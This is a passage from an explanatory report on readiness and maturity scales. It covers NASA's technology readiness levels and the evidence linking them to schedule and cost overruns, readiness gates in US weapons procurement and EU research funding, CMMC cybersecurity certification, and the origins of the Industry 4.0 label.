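In all these regulatory systems, the level, or a description that amounts to one, decides which rules a company faces. Two Level 4 taxis can both need approval, and one can fail because its evidence is poor. The boundary below Level 3 gives companies a reason to keep their systems under it. Driver assistance is covered by UN Regulation No. 171 instead of No. 185, and it needs no testing permit in California. A company whose system drives nearly as well as a Level 3 one can therefore avoid the safety case by requiring the driver to keep watching, even though drivers are bad at this.

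## What do technology readiness levels measure, and do they predict delay and cost?

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) rate a technology from 1 to 9 and, unlike SAE levels, are based on what tests have already shown. On average, projects that start with low-TRL technology run later and cost more than those that start with high-TRL technology. Projects that start at the same level still differ widely in delay and cost, and researchers have rarely tested their forecasting models on new projects.

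### From seven levels to nine

Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived the first scale in 1974, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. NASA didn't formally define its seven levels until 1989, when Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen published the first account of them. Researchers and mission planners had tended to disagree about when a technology was ready. A researcher might call a sensor ready once it worked on a lab bench, while a planner needed to know whether it would survive a launch.

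NASA moved to nine levels in the 1990s. Mankins (1995), in *Technology Readiness Levels*, described each of them in detail and gave examples.

| TRL | What somebody has shown | An example from Mankins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic scientific principles | Measuring how a new fibre's strength changes with temperature |
| 2 | A possible use, still speculative | Proposing telescope sensors made of a new superconductor |
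| 3 | By analysis and laboratory experiment, that the central idea works | Producing the super-cooled hydrogen that a new kind of rocket would need |
| 4 | That the basic parts work together in a laboratory | Testing control software on a bench with real gyroscopes and simulated flight data |
| 5 | That more realistic parts work together in a relevant environment | Testing a new solar array in a vacuum chamber under artificial sunlight |
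| 6 | That a representative model or prototype works in a relevant environment | Flying a small working radiator on the Space Shuttle |
| 7 | That a prototype at or near full scale works in space | The Mars Pathfinder rover, as a trial for later small rovers |
| 8 | That the finished system passes its tests for flight | Loading new control software into the Hubble Space Telescope and testing it |
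| 9 | That the finished system works on a real mission | Fixing the last problems in the first 30 days or so after launch |

Mankins thought that reaching TRL 4 would probably cost several times as much as reaching TRL 3, and TRL 5 several times as much as TRL 4. TRL 8 is typically the most expensive level to reach.

The US Department of Defense has required TRLs in new procurement programmes since 2001 (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015, *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*). Oil companies, power-equipment makers and the European Commission's research programme have also adopted the scale. A NASA presentation (2023) lists a 2004 guide from the US Department of Energy and a 2008 handbook from the European Space Agency. The scale is also an international standard, ISO 16290, and the body that writes Europe's space standards drafted a handbook on applying it (ECSS, 2016).

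These organisations don't all use the same definitions. GAO, which audits US government spending for Congress, prints separate definitions for the Defense Department, NASA and the Energy Department in its guide to readiness assessments. Olechowski and colleagues found at least three customised versions within one engineering company, Alstom.

### One instrument from TRL 3 to TRL 7

Suppose a team wants to measure carbon dioxide from orbit with a laser. The instrument would send pulses to the ground at two wavelengths, only one of which the gas absorbs, and the team would work out the amount of gas from the difference between the echoes. At TRL 2 this is only an idea with some rough calculations behind it. Under the definitions that Mankins gave, the team would then need the following evidence:

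- **TRL 3:** The team calculates how much light the gas should absorb, then confirms the figure in the laboratory with a sealed tube of carbon dioxide.
- **TRL 4:** It connects a laser, a detector and electronics on a bench and shows that together they are precise enough. Engineers call this rough assembly a breadboard.
- **TRL 5:** It builds much more realistic hardware, with a proper power supply and mounting, and tests it in a chamber that reproduces the vacuum and temperatures of orbit.
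- **TRL 6:** It builds a representative prototype of the whole instrument, which works in the same kind of conditions.
- **TRL 7:** It flies a prototype at or near full size, which works in space.

The difference between TRL 4 and TRL 5 depends on the phrase "relevant environment". Leete, Romero and colleagues explain in *Technology Readiness Level Assessment Process as Applied to NASA Earth Science Missions* that in NASA's assessments this means the critical part of the operating conditions. For the laser, that might be vacuum, heat and cold, which a chamber on the ground can supply. The radiator in the table relies on liquid droplets that behave differently in weightlessness, so its team has to test it in space even for TRL 6, which costs nearly as much as TRL 7.

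The laser team may also go straight from a ground test to building the version that will fly, if the instrument is low-risk. Mankins wrote that not every technology goes through TRL 6 or TRL 7, because the demonstrations at those levels serve mainly to reassure managers.

Suppose the finished instrument has worked in Earth orbit for three years, which puts it at TRL 9, and another team wants an identical copy for a probe to Jupiter, where the radiation is far stronger. Under NASA's *Appendix G Technology Assessment/Insertion*, part of the agency's systems engineering handbook, the copy initially drops to TRL 5. Assessors may raise it to TRL 6 or 7, but not 9, if analysis shows that the new conditions are close enough to the old ones. A TRL applies to a technology in a particular use, so a planner who finds "TRL 9" in a catalogue may still have much work to do if the planned use is different.

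### Delay in 28 NASA programmes

In *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007) compared the planned and actual durations of 28 NASA programmes. They expressed the difference as a percentage of the planned duration, so a programme planned for 60 months that took 75 slipped by 25%. To give each programme one starting level, they averaged the TRLs of its components, weighted by cost, and rounded down, so an average of 4.62 counted as TRL 4.

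They also fitted a smooth curve to the worst slippage at each level. The last column follows from that curve.

| TRL at the start | Average slippage | Worst case on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 209% |
| 5 | 57% | 118% |
| 6 | 20% | 67% |
| 7 | 19% | 38% |
| 8 | 7% | 21% |

The average delay falls at every step, but delays vary widely within each level. At every level, at least one programme finished almost exactly on schedule. A programme that starts at TRL 4 and is planned to take five years might therefore take five years or, on the fitted curve, more than fifteen.

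The differences between levels are also uneven. Average slippage is 37 percentage points lower when work starts at TRL 6 rather than TRL 5, but only one point lower at TRL 7 than at TRL 6. Congress's auditors had advised the Defense Department to accept nothing below TRL 6 and preferably to wait for TRL 7. The averages support the TRL 6 minimum much more strongly than the preference for TRL 7, though the worst cases do improve at TRL 7.

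Dubos and colleagues used their results to recommend that a programme starting at TRL 6 add at least 30% to its schedule, which should give it about an even chance of finishing within the extended schedule. A margin of 43% should give an 80% chance, and 56% a 95% chance. These figures assume that slippage follows a symmetrical bell curve, and about six programmes per level are too few to confirm that. Later work by two of the team found that the time technologies take to move up a level is skewed, with a few very long cases, so the larger margins may well be too small.

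They also reported that the level accounted for 94% of the variation in average slippage. That figure describes a curve drawn through five averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between programmes, so it doesn't show that the level predicts slippage almost perfectly. Edmund Conrow, a risk-management specialist, got 26% when he ran his own regression on data from the same source. When he repeated the original calculations and corrected for the small number of points, he got 52% and 2%.

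### What a forecasting model has to assume

Conrow's figures appear in a review by El-Khoury and Kenley (2014), in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, who sorted such models by how much they take for granted. They found four assumptions, each stronger than the one before:

1. The levels mark successive points in a technology's development.
2. Each step has its own typical duration or cost, distinct from those of other steps.
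3. The steps are related, so a technology that moved quickly at first will probably keep doing so.
4. The number itself measures maturity and risk.

They tested these on two datasets. One covered 19 NASA aeronautical technologies, with durations that staff recalled in interviews. It included only technologies that reached at least TRL 6, so it can't show how often projects fail. The other covered 582 US Army technologies, but it used the dates planners had projected rather than the actual dates.

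To test the first assumption, they looked at how much the remaining time to TRL 9 varied between technologies. The standard deviation was over 10 years for technologies at TRL 5 or below and 5.6 years at TRL 6, which they took as support for the auditors' advice. But most of the drop comes from one technology, the tiltrotor (an aircraft whose rotors swivel so that it can take off like a helicopter), which spent 22 years between TRL 5 and TRL 6. Without it, the standard deviation is at most about 6.4 years at TRL 5 and 4.4 years at TRL 6. Uncertainty still shrinks as fewer steps remain, but the drop at TRL 6 is much less sharp.

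The Army data supported the second assumption, because the steps differed in length by more than chance would explain. But these were promised dates, so the result mainly shows that planners expect the steps to differ in length.

The evidence supports the third assumption only for the early steps. Technologies that moved quickly from TRL 2 to 3 also tended to move quickly from 3 to 4, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. Speed in these steps had almost no relation to speed above TRL 6, perhaps because a research laboratory usually hands the technology to a different organisation at about that point. Fast progress in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to how long the final system will take to build.

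El-Khoury and Kenley's model, which used each technology's own history, cut the typical forecasting error by 15% compared with giving every technology the same median. They tested it by repeatedly resampling the same 19 technologies, and advised using the simple medians until someone confirms the improvement on more data.

They found only partial support for the fourth assumption. A technology at TRL 6 may still need long and expensive development, while another at TRL 2 may be easy to develop. A low level also makes an overrun more likely but does not indicate how much it will cost. Averaging the levels is also a problem because TRLs form an ordinal scale.

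### Defence programmes, warheads and energy projects

Kamp and Malalla, in *System Maturity Estimation During Program Execution*, used 151 observations of major US defence programmes from 2007 to 2017. Their main models estimate a programme's maturity from its schedule growth, testing record and other features, whereas a planner would want to predict schedule growth from maturity. Programmes whose schedules had grown more tended to be less mature. One model correctly classified 11 of 14 observations that had not been used to build it. Coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in 35.

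Another model classified programmes as TRL 5–7 or TRL 8–9 with 73% accuracy, compared with 54% for always choosing TRL 8–9. Kamp and Malalla inferred the TRLs from the tests each programme had completed, so a formal assessment might have given different levels. The models support the link between immaturity and delay, but a manager can't use them to work out how late a TRL 5 programme will be.

*Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons* (Metcalf, Schendt and Vera, 2022) provides the kind of forecast planners need, estimating how long a weapon component will take to get from its present TRL to TRL 8, when its first production unit is complete. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's warheads, records the TRL of each major component. Metcalf, Schendt and Vera used these records for about 400 components to calculate the average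 time and the spread for each step between levels, then combined the steps. A simulation can then repeatedly draw a random duration for every component to produce a range of dates for the whole weapon.

Large projects are often late because they need many components to be ready. A warhead modernisation has 30 to 50 major components. If each of 40 components independently had a 95% chance of being ready by a certain date, the chance that all 40 were ready would be 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. Metcalf and colleagues treat the last phase as finished when 95% of the components reach TRL 8, reasoning that managers can change the plan or add staff to finish the rest.

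The method has several weaknesses, most of which the team acknowledged. Where the records skipped a level, the team placed it halfway between its neighbours. Components that had already reached TRL 7 or 8 were probably the easier ones, which would make the estimates too short. The model also leaves out dependencies between components. The team compared its forecast for a new warhead with the official plan and with earlier programmes, but didn't test the model on a completed programme that had been left out of its data. The team altered the published results because the real ones were not cleared for release, so outsiders can't check the model's accuracy either.

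Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, has modelled whether publicly funded energy projects reach TRL 7 or higher. The strongest predictors were a project's starting level, its expected final level and its duration. The lead organisation's size had a weak effect, and the amount of funding had no significant effect once the model included the other factors.

The consultancy then combined the chances of individual projects into a forecast for a whole portfolio. If three projects have chances of 80%, 50% and 20%, a funder should expect 1.5 successes on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8), or 92%. The 92% figure assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful if they all rely on the same supplier or subsidy. Technopolis Group describes the model's predictive power as strong, but its summary gives neither the number of projects nor an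 accuracy figure. The model forecasts whether a project will succeed, but not how late it will be or how much it will cost.

### The evidence on cost

Most of the cost figures come from US defence. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 programmes in which those that started system development at TRL 7 or higher finished practically on time and on budget. The others ran 20 months late on average, and their development costs grew by 32%.

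*Use of TRL in the systems engineering toolbox* (Bakke and Haskins, 2018) reports similar results from an analysis by Dacus, which used a recommended limit on how far any technology in a project could fall short of TRL 8. Projects within the limit averaged a delay of 7.7 months and a cost overrun of 3.2%, compared with 31.2 months and 35.5% for projects that exceeded it.

The studies agree that immature technology goes with delay and higher cost, but they are less independent than they look. Bakke and Haskins list seven that took their numbers from one NASA database or built on an earlier analysis by Lee and Thomas, whose data Dubos and colleagues also used. The comparisons also don't prove that immaturity caused the overruns, since programmes that take risks on new technology are probably more ambitious in other ways too. Measuring readiness doesn't seem to help much by itself. Olechowski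 and colleagues mention research that found no significant correlation between holding formal readiness assessments and programme performance.

There is even less evidence on the cost of moving up a single level. NASA's cost specialists heard in 2011 that there was no known good method, supported by data, for estimating the cost of raising a technology's TRL. *Technology Estimating* (Cole, Reeves and colleagues, 2013) describes NASA's attempt to develop one.

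*Part 2*, Klessova and Engell's short article on predicting effort, uses 38 developments in industrial information technology to score each step by how much work it needs. The scores rise with the level. Within a project, the staff time spent on a technology grew roughly in line with its total score, but the time per point varied between projects. A manager would therefore need records from similar projects to convert scores into months. Klessova and Engell checked the scores against the same 38 developments, so how well the scores would work on other developments is unknown.

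### What a single number leaves out

Olechowski and colleagues interviewed people at seven organisations, including NASA, BP, Raytheon and Google, and identified 15 problems with using TRLs. The interviews show that these problems occur, but not how often.

The scale rates components one at a time, but many failures happen where components meet. Even if the laser and the detector in the carbon dioxide instrument were each at TRL 7, electrical noise from the laser's power supply could ruin the detector's readings. A manager at BP with 18 years in the industry said that many of the big mistakes he had seen came from poor management of such interfaces. NASA deals with this by giving an assembly a lower level than its parts if nobody has yet made them work as a unit, though engineers have to judge how much lower.

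NASA also rates a system by its least mature part, so one element at TRL 2 puts the whole system at TRL 2. This is safer than averaging the levels. Bakke and Haskins describe a comparison of six technologies all at TRL 6 with six at levels 4, 5, 5, 7, 7 and 8. Both sets average 6, but the mixed set has a higher risk of delay.

The lowest level can mislead in the other direction. An engineering manager at BP gave the example of a blowout preventer, the safety device that seals an oil well in an emergency. It needed new valves that nobody had tested under the sea, which put the valves, and so the entire device, at TRL 3. Senior managers were alarmed, although a test in a pressure chamber could have raised the valves to TRL 5 quickly and with little effort. A TRL records what a team has done but doesn't measure how hard the next step will be.

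The scores depend on who gives them. A manager at John Deere said people who favour a technology always rate it higher than their colleagues do. NASA's Earth science division noticed in 2011 that its instrument teams were applying the definitions inconsistently. It then had teams fill in a workbook of yes-or-no questions, and reviewers from several NASA centres checked the answers. Leete and colleagues assessed 14 instruments this way, found them to be between TRL 4 and TRL 7, and judged the process generally successful.

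Without such checks, ratings can differ widely. Bakke and Haskins cite a 2009 survey in which developers and managers looked at the same data and gave ratings up to three levels apart. They disagreed partly about what counts as a relevant environment. A gap of three levels matters to a forecast because, by the averages that Dubos and colleagues found, a project planned to take five years would take about nine from TRL 4 but only six from TRL 7.

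### Scales for integration and difficulty

Other scales are meant to fill these gaps. An integration readiness level rates the connection between two components from 1 to 9, so it could show that the laser and detector have never run together. A system readiness level combines the component and integration ratings into one figure between 0 and 1. Critics object that this averages numbers that shouldn't be averaged, and that it treats integration as separate from readiness when it is part of it. A team at John Deere tried the calculation on one of its projects and gave up because the mathematics didn't work.

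Difficulty scales instead rate the work that remains. NASA follows its TRL assessment with a rating called the advancement degree of difficulty, which covers what a team must do to reach the next level. A valve that needs only a short pressure test would score very differently from one that needs a new alloy, even if both were at TRL 3. BP charted more than 500 components by TRL and marked each as low, medium or high difficulty. Such a chart is probably more useful to a manager than any single combined score, because it shows which low-TRL components deserve money and attention.

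Adding another scale doesn't necessarily provide better information. Metcalf and colleagues repeated their warhead analysis with manufacturing readiness levels, which are supposed to show whether a factory can make a component reliably, and found that these didn't drive the schedule. Production sites had often set the levels to match the programme's milestones, whether or not they could make the part. TRLs have other gaps besides manufacturing, and EPRI's *Program on Technology Innovation*, a review for electricity companies, recommends supplementing them with measures of commercial, institutional and operational readiness.

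### Base rates and counting levels

The slippage figures for NASA's programmes are base rates, records of how often, or by how much, something happened in a group of similar cases. A manager whose programme starts at TRL 6 can see from them that earlier programmes at that level overran their schedules by 20% on average, with overruns ranging from almost nothing to about two-thirds. The number 6 only identifies the comparable programmes, so a letter or a colour could replace it.

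Forecasting from the level alone assumes that each step takes about the same time. In the NASA data that El-Khoury and Kenley used, the tiltrotor went from TRL 1 to TRL 5, four of the eight steps, in six years. On that assumption it would have reached TRL 9 in another six years, but it took 41. This is the most extreme case in the data, but no one could have foreseen it by counting levels, whereas a base rate reported with its spread at least shows how far past cases have differed from the average.

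Base rates need records of suitable past projects, which are often hard to find. Nobody has built a habitat on the Moon, for example, so *Schedule Risks Due to Delays in Advanced Technology Development*, by Reeves, Kayat and Lim, suggests estimating delays for a Moon base from substitutes such as research stations in the Arctic and under the sea. Real projects are useful because their durations already include the effects of budget cuts, politics and technical trouble. But a forecaster also needs to know whether each project had enough money and whether a mission was waiting for the result, which old records seldom show.

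A base rate can also go out of date once people act on it. The percentages from Dubos and colleagues measure how far NASA programmes overran their original schedules, not how long development takes. If managers respond by adding 30% to every schedule that starts at TRL 6, later programmes will slip less against their plans, and adding another 30% would correct for the same error twice.

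## What happens when funding and procurement depend on a level?

The US Defense Department considers how ready a technology is before it starts developing a weapon, the EU uses readiness levels to sort research grants, and American defence contractors need a specified cybersecurity level to win many contracts. These checks have probably prevented some expensive mistakes, but they also give people a reason to overstate their level or look for a way to avoid the check. For weapons, there is better evidence that programmes avoid the check than that they inflate their scores.

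### The American weapons gate

*Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, examined 23 technologies from six successful companies and five weapon programmes. The auditors asked managers to rate how ready each technology had been when it went into a product. Programmes that started with key technologies at TRL 6 to 8 were meeting their cost and schedule targets. Those that accepted TRL 5 or lower had significant overruns. One of these, an Army anti-tank munition, began development with its key technologies at TRL 2 and 3. Its costs grew by 88% and its schedule by 62%.

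GAO recommended that technologies reach roughly TRL 7 before the Defense Department commits to developing and producing a weapon. The evidence was only suggestive, because GAO had chosen the companies for their success and the managers gave their ratings after they knew how the projects had gone. However, later figures on delays in NASA programmes also support the recommendation.

In January 2006, Congress wrote a technology requirement for major weapon programmes into law. Under the version in the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* (2016), a programme could not enter full development until a senior official certified that its technology "has been demonstrated in a relevant environment". An independent review had to support the certification. The law does not specify a TRL, but this wording is closest to TRL 6, one level below what GAO wanted.

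The official could waive the requirement if the department could not otherwise meet critical national security objectives. Congress had to receive the reasons within 30 days, and budget documents had to state prominently that the programme had not met all the conditions. Officials could also waive other conditions, such as affordability. A U.S. Air Force template letter for those waivers already includes the national security finding and leaves blanks for the programme's name and the rationale. The template suggests that waivers were routine, but it doesn't show how often officials used them.

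In December 2024 Congress weakened the certification requirement. Under the amended U.S. Code, the official only has to confirm having considered 15 factors, one of which is whether the technology has been demonstrated. Congress also removed the waiver, presumably because there was no longer a certification to waive. Under this text, an official could apparently find that nobody has demonstrated the technology and still approve the programme, as long as Congress gets a written record within 15 days. An amendment in December 2025 kept the technology factor, according to the history printed with the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs*.

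### A faster route without the gate

Some very expensive programmes don't face even this test when they start. They use the middle tier of acquisition, a pathway meant to deliver prototypes or working equipment within five years. By law, programmes on this pathway don't count as major programmes, whatever they cost.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programmes that joined this pathway between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. GAO generally counts TRL 6 or lower as immature, but it accepts TRL 6 for satellites because testing in space is difficult. Some of the programmes had technologies at TRL 3 or 4. Two hypersonic weapons that started with immature technology have delayed moving to the next stage by at least a year. The project to fit new engines to the B-52 bomber is now expected to take 14 years from joining the pathway to providing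 an initial capability.

GAO also found 11 programmes that had started without identifying any critical technologies, which are new technologies that the weapon depends on. Identifying them triggers an assessment, so a programme that lists none can't receive a low score. GAO doesn't accuse anyone of leaving the list blank on purpose. The Army took seven years to identify the critical technologies for its XM30 infantry vehicle, and then rated several of them immature.

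GAO's example of success is the F-15EX fighter, which started with every critical technology at TRL 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. But it updates an aircraft that first flew in the 1970s, so it would probably have been one of the easier programmes under any rules.

The department's policy on this pathway is vague. It excludes programmes that mainly develop technology but also allows programmes to use the pathway to speed up "capability maturation". GAO recommended that programmes either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. The department agreed, as it had generally agreed with GAO's advice in 1999.

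### Readiness levels in European funding

The EU mostly uses technology readiness levels (TRLs) to divide up research money. An expert group of representatives from large industries recommended the scale to the European Commission in 2011, and it spread through the research programme Horizon 2020. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017) reports, for example, that projects on paper-based electronics were to start at TRL 3 and aim for TRL 5, while nanotechnology projects were to start at TRL 4 or 5 and aim for TRL 6. The chapter on health didn't use the levels.

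The current programme still uses the scale. In its draft 2026–27 plan for digital technology, industry and space, *Horizon Europe* (2025), the European Commission promises investment "across different technology readiness levels". The whole work programme for those two years has a budget of €14 billion, according to EUbusiness' *14 billion funding for Horizon Europe research and innovation*.

Héder mainly criticizes the EU for adopting NASA's numbers without the practices that made them useful. NASA's original scheme had different thresholds for different parts. Electronics could fly after ground tests at level 5, but propulsion needed at least level 6 and preferably 7. NASA and the Defense Department also had guides for assessors. The EU had nothing similar for most fields, so applicants largely rated themselves. EURAXESS, the EU's portal for researchers, describes the scale as "self-declared"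 and possibly different between sectors.

Funding also seems poorly matched to the cost of each level. A chief scientist at Boeing found that most projects reached TRL 6 before 10% of their total funds had been committed, which leaves most of the cost for the last three levels. Yet the expected grant under a Horizon 2020 scheme for bringing nearly finished products to market was €1–2 million per project, about the same as under schemes for earlier stages.

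Héder also thinks the expert group was wrong to treat every abandoned project as a policy failure. If 10% of projects drop out at each of the eight steps from TRL 1 to TRL 9, 43% reach TRL 9 (0.9⁸). If 20% drop out at each step, only 17% do. NASA expected to end some early projects every year to make room for new ones. A funder that wants nearly every project to reach TRL 9 will either avoid risky ideas or keep paying for bad ones.

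A high level can also go out of date. SHA-1, a method for checking that nobody has altered a digital file, was fully proven in the 1990s. By 2015, cheaper computing had cut the cost of attacking it to about $100,000. The scale has no level for a technology that used to work. *The TRL Scale as a R&I Policy Tool*, by EARTO, an association of European research organisations, makes the related objection that the scale leaves out feedback. A factory trial can send a technology back to the laboratory, often as a normal part of development.

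Hardly any of the projects required to use the levels had ended when Héder wrote, so these criticisms address the policy's design, not its results. Héder also saw advantages in a common vocabulary for countries with different engineering traditions and in a scale that encourages testing.

The EU considered a much higher threshold for its Net-Zero Industry Act, which supports factories that make clean technology. The Commission's 2023 proposal would have required most of the technologies it covered to be at TRL 8 or above. The Act adopted in 2024 instead defines its scope mainly by listing technologies, such as solar panels and batteries. A list reduces disputes over whether a particular battery has reached TRL 8, but someone has to update it.

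In July 2025, the Commission proposed €175 billion for the next research programme, which would run from 2028 to 2034. It also proposed linking the programme closely to a new European Competitiveness Fund, so that successful research could move on to industrial production. This could ease the hand-off between funders, provided that a project finishing under one fund can meet the entry conditions of the other.

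### A cybersecurity level with legal force

The US Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) descends from a scale for software suppliers. In the late 1980s Watts Humphrey and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University began work on what became the Capability Maturity Model, to help the Defense Department judge which contractors could deliver software reliably. Its five levels were Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Managed and Optimizing. Success depends on individual effort at the first level, while an organisation at the last uses measurements to keep improving how it works. Like Nolan's stages of computing, these levels describe a path for an organisation to follow.

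The first version of CMMC, in 2020, also had five levels and assessed both which protections a company had and how well it managed its security. In 2021 the department cut the levels to three and dropped the separate tests of management. "Maturity" is still in the name, but the level a company needs now depends mainly on the information it handles. A supplier that sees only routine contract information may never need more than Level 1.

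| CMMC level | Information the contractor handles | Security requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information | 15 basic ones | The company, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 | The company or an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The same, for the most sensitive programmes | The 110, plus 24 more | The government, every three years |

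The contracting rule took effect on 10 November 2025, at first requiring mainly self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Its timetable has outside assessments starting at Level 2 on 10 November 2026 and at Level 3 a year later. The requirement is due to cover all applicable contracts from 10 November 2028.

A Level 2 assessment starts at 110 points and deducts one, three or five for each unmet requirement, so the lowest possible score is −203. A company with at least 88 points can receive a conditional pass if the remaining gaps are minor, and then has 180 days to fix them. A senior official must also affirm every year that the company still complies.

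A false affirmation can expose the company to a case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. Whistleblowers can bring a case and receive a share of the money. The company is liable only if it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and if the falsehood mattered to the government's decision to pay.

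The defence contractor MORSECORP settled such a case for $4.6 million in March 2025. The case concerned an older rule under which contractors reported scores for the same 110 requirements. According to the US Justice Department, the company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told it that the true score was −142, but it didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. Because the company settled, no court decided whether it had broken the law.

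### Do gates inflate scores?

MORSECORP's two scores were 246 points apart, but one case isn't enough to estimate how many contractors overstate their security. A whistleblower exposed the discrepancy, and less extreme cases probably attract less attention.

The evidence for readiness levels is mostly indirect. GAO's *Employing Best Practices Can Shape Better Weapon System Decisions* (2000) describes built-in incentives to start weapon programmes too early, exaggerate their performance and understate their risks. Those incentives existed before the Defense Department required TRLs, so the levels didn't create them. The closest evidence is that nuclear weapons sites set manufacturing levels to match their milestones, but those levels belong to a different scale.

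A rating that is too high may also be honest, since assessors often disagree, and *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity* notes that nobody has thoroughly validated NASA's scale. To separate inflation from disagreement, independent assessors could re-rate projects on both sides of a threshold. If the original ratings cluster just above the threshold and the new ones don't, people probably inflated the original ratings to meet it. In Europe, ratings could also be too low, since a call for projects starting at TRL 4 gives a team at TRL 6 a reason to underrate itself.

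Legal penalties are less likely to deter companies from inflating readiness levels than from reporting false cybersecurity scores. An investigator can check whether a company encrypts its files, but would find it much harder to prove that an engineer lied in calling a test chamber a "relevant environment", because experts disagree about what the phrase means.

### Projects stranded between funders

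In 1999 GAO found that the Defense Department typically stopped funding its research organisations once a technology reached TRL 5. If weapon programmes may accept a technology only once it reaches TRL 7, nobody is clearly responsible for funding the work in between, where costs often start to rise. Managers therefore moved immature technologies into weapon programmes, which had much larger budgets. In 2026 GAO described a similar practice on the fast pathway, where programmes had no other way to finish developing their technologies.

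NASA's early plans dealt with this by overlapping the stages. Its basic research programmes covered levels 1 to 4 and its focused ones levels 3 to 7, so a project could find its next funder before leaving its current one. Héder found no such deliberate overlap in the EU's calls. The scale isn't the only cause of the EU's problem, though, because the expert group recommended it partly to address research that was already failing to reach the market.

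### What a crude gate can still do

A gate gives managers grounds for refusing immature technology. Ford's product managers had the authority to do so, while the manager of the Army's anti-tank munition had to accept it. When a new weapon ejection system for the Virginia-class submarine failed to mature, the Navy used an existing one. The Comanche helicopter's requirements were too rigid to allow such a substitution, and the programme ran late and over budget. A fixed threshold will sometimes hold back a technology that would have worked, but waiting costs much less when only a small laboratory team is involved than when a whole weapon programme depends on the technology.

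A gate can save less time than the reduction in schedule slip suggests. Suppose a technology needs six years to mature and the weapon then takes four years to build. If the programme waits for the technology, it starts in year six, takes the planned four years and finishes on time. If it starts immediately with an optimistic six-year plan, it finishes four years late, a slip of 67%. The weapon arrives in year ten either way, but waiting saves the cost of running a full programme for the first six years.

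Reaching the required level also shouldn't count as approval. Ford's Jaguar team turned down a night-vision system that had reached TRL 8 because it didn't meet the cost target.

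## What did Industry 4.0 and Society 5.0 predict, and what did they change?

"Industry 4.0" and "Society 5.0" name eras, so nobody can check them the way an assessor checks whether a laser has worked in a vacuum chamber. German engineers introduced "Industry 4.0" in 2011 for factories in which machines, parts and suppliers exchange data over a network. Japan's government introduced "Society 5.0" in 2016 for a whole society built on similar technology. National figures don't show the large gains that German forecasters expected by 2025, though nobody knows how German industry would have done without the new technology. The names had more effect on how governments organised research and how companies agreed on technical standards.

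### A revolution announced in advance

Henning Kagermann, Wolfgang Wahlster and Wolf-Dieter Lukas presented "Industrie 4.0" at the Hannover trade fair in April 2011. Kagermann had run the software company SAP, Wahlster was a professor of artificial intelligence, and Lukas was a senior official at the research ministry. The German government adopted the idea later that year. On 8 April 2013 a working group gave Chancellor Angela Merkel its final recommendations, and the next day three industry associations founded the Plattform Industrie 4.0 to coordinate the work, according to acatech's *Industrie 4.0*. Kagermann then led acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering.

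The "4" comes from a count of industrial revolutions in the working group's report. Water and steam power mechanised production at the end of the 18th century. Electricity and the division of labour brought mass production around the start of the 20th, and electronics and computers automated it from about 1970. The fourth would come from "cyber-physical systems", machines with sensors and software that communicate with one another and adjust what they do. For example, a pump housing might carry a chip with the customer's order, which a milling machine could read to choose the right program. The factory could then make a single customised pump for little more than the cost of a standard one.

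Much of this already existed. Carmakers had long put a barcode on each car body so that workers could fit the options its buyer had ordered. The working group predicted that such methods would spread to most of industry and connect whole chains of suppliers.

The phrase "industrial revolution" became common in English only after 1884, when Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the subject were published, about a century after the first steam-driven mills. Toynbee could look at what had happened to wages, towns and output, while the German engineers behind Industry 4.0 had only a few pilot projects and a forecast.

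### Disputes over the count

Economists and historians disagree about whether there have been three industrial revolutions so far. Carlota Perez, who studies long waves of technology, counts five since 1771, with separate ones for railways, steel, and cars and oil. Robert Gordon counts three, but his second includes running water and indoor toilets, which changed homes at least as much as factories. Economic historians have found that output per person in Britain grew by well under 1% a year during the first revolution, so even that one looks more like a slow acceleration than a sudden break.

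The present era has no settled number either. In the 1980s, the American economist Walt Rostow used "fourth industrial revolution" to mean microelectronics, genetic engineering, new materials and lasers. In 2012, a year after the Hannover launch, *The Economist* called the digitisation of manufacturing the third industrial revolution.

A historian can defend any of these counts, depending on whether the subject is energy, factory organisation or daily life. The choice matters more for a forecaster. Someone who accepts the German count may expect the fourth revolution to raise output as much as electricity did, because both are on the same list. Someone who sees networked machines as a late part of the computer revolution would more naturally expect gradual gains like those of the previous twenty years.

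### Industry 4.0 as a policy project

The sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer read more than 220 texts from 2009 to 2015 and concluded that economic worries rather than new machines started the campaign, which she describes as successful public relations. After the financial crisis, consultancies warned that Germany, Japan and the United States were losing ground to Asian manufacturers. In January 2011 the World Economic Forum began three initiatives on manufacturing with managers from companies such as Volkswagen, Bosch and Daimler. The Hannover launch followed three months later.

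This explains why the founding documents contain so much about growth and so little about what would change in a particular factory. The timing is weaker evidence, because the German working group reports that its initiative also began in January 2011, so it may have developed alongside the Davos projects instead of growing out of them.

Reischauer (2018), in *Industry 4.0 as policy-driven discourse to institutionalize innovation systems in manufacturing*, is less suspicious of the people involved. He thinks calling Industry 4.0 a revolution does little to clarify what it is, and sees it instead as a policy-led debate that ties companies and universities into lasting arrangements for innovation. Schroeder, in *Germany's Industrie 4.0 Strategy*, likewise notes that no other recent German debate about growth had such strong backing from state research policy and such close links to employers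 and unions.

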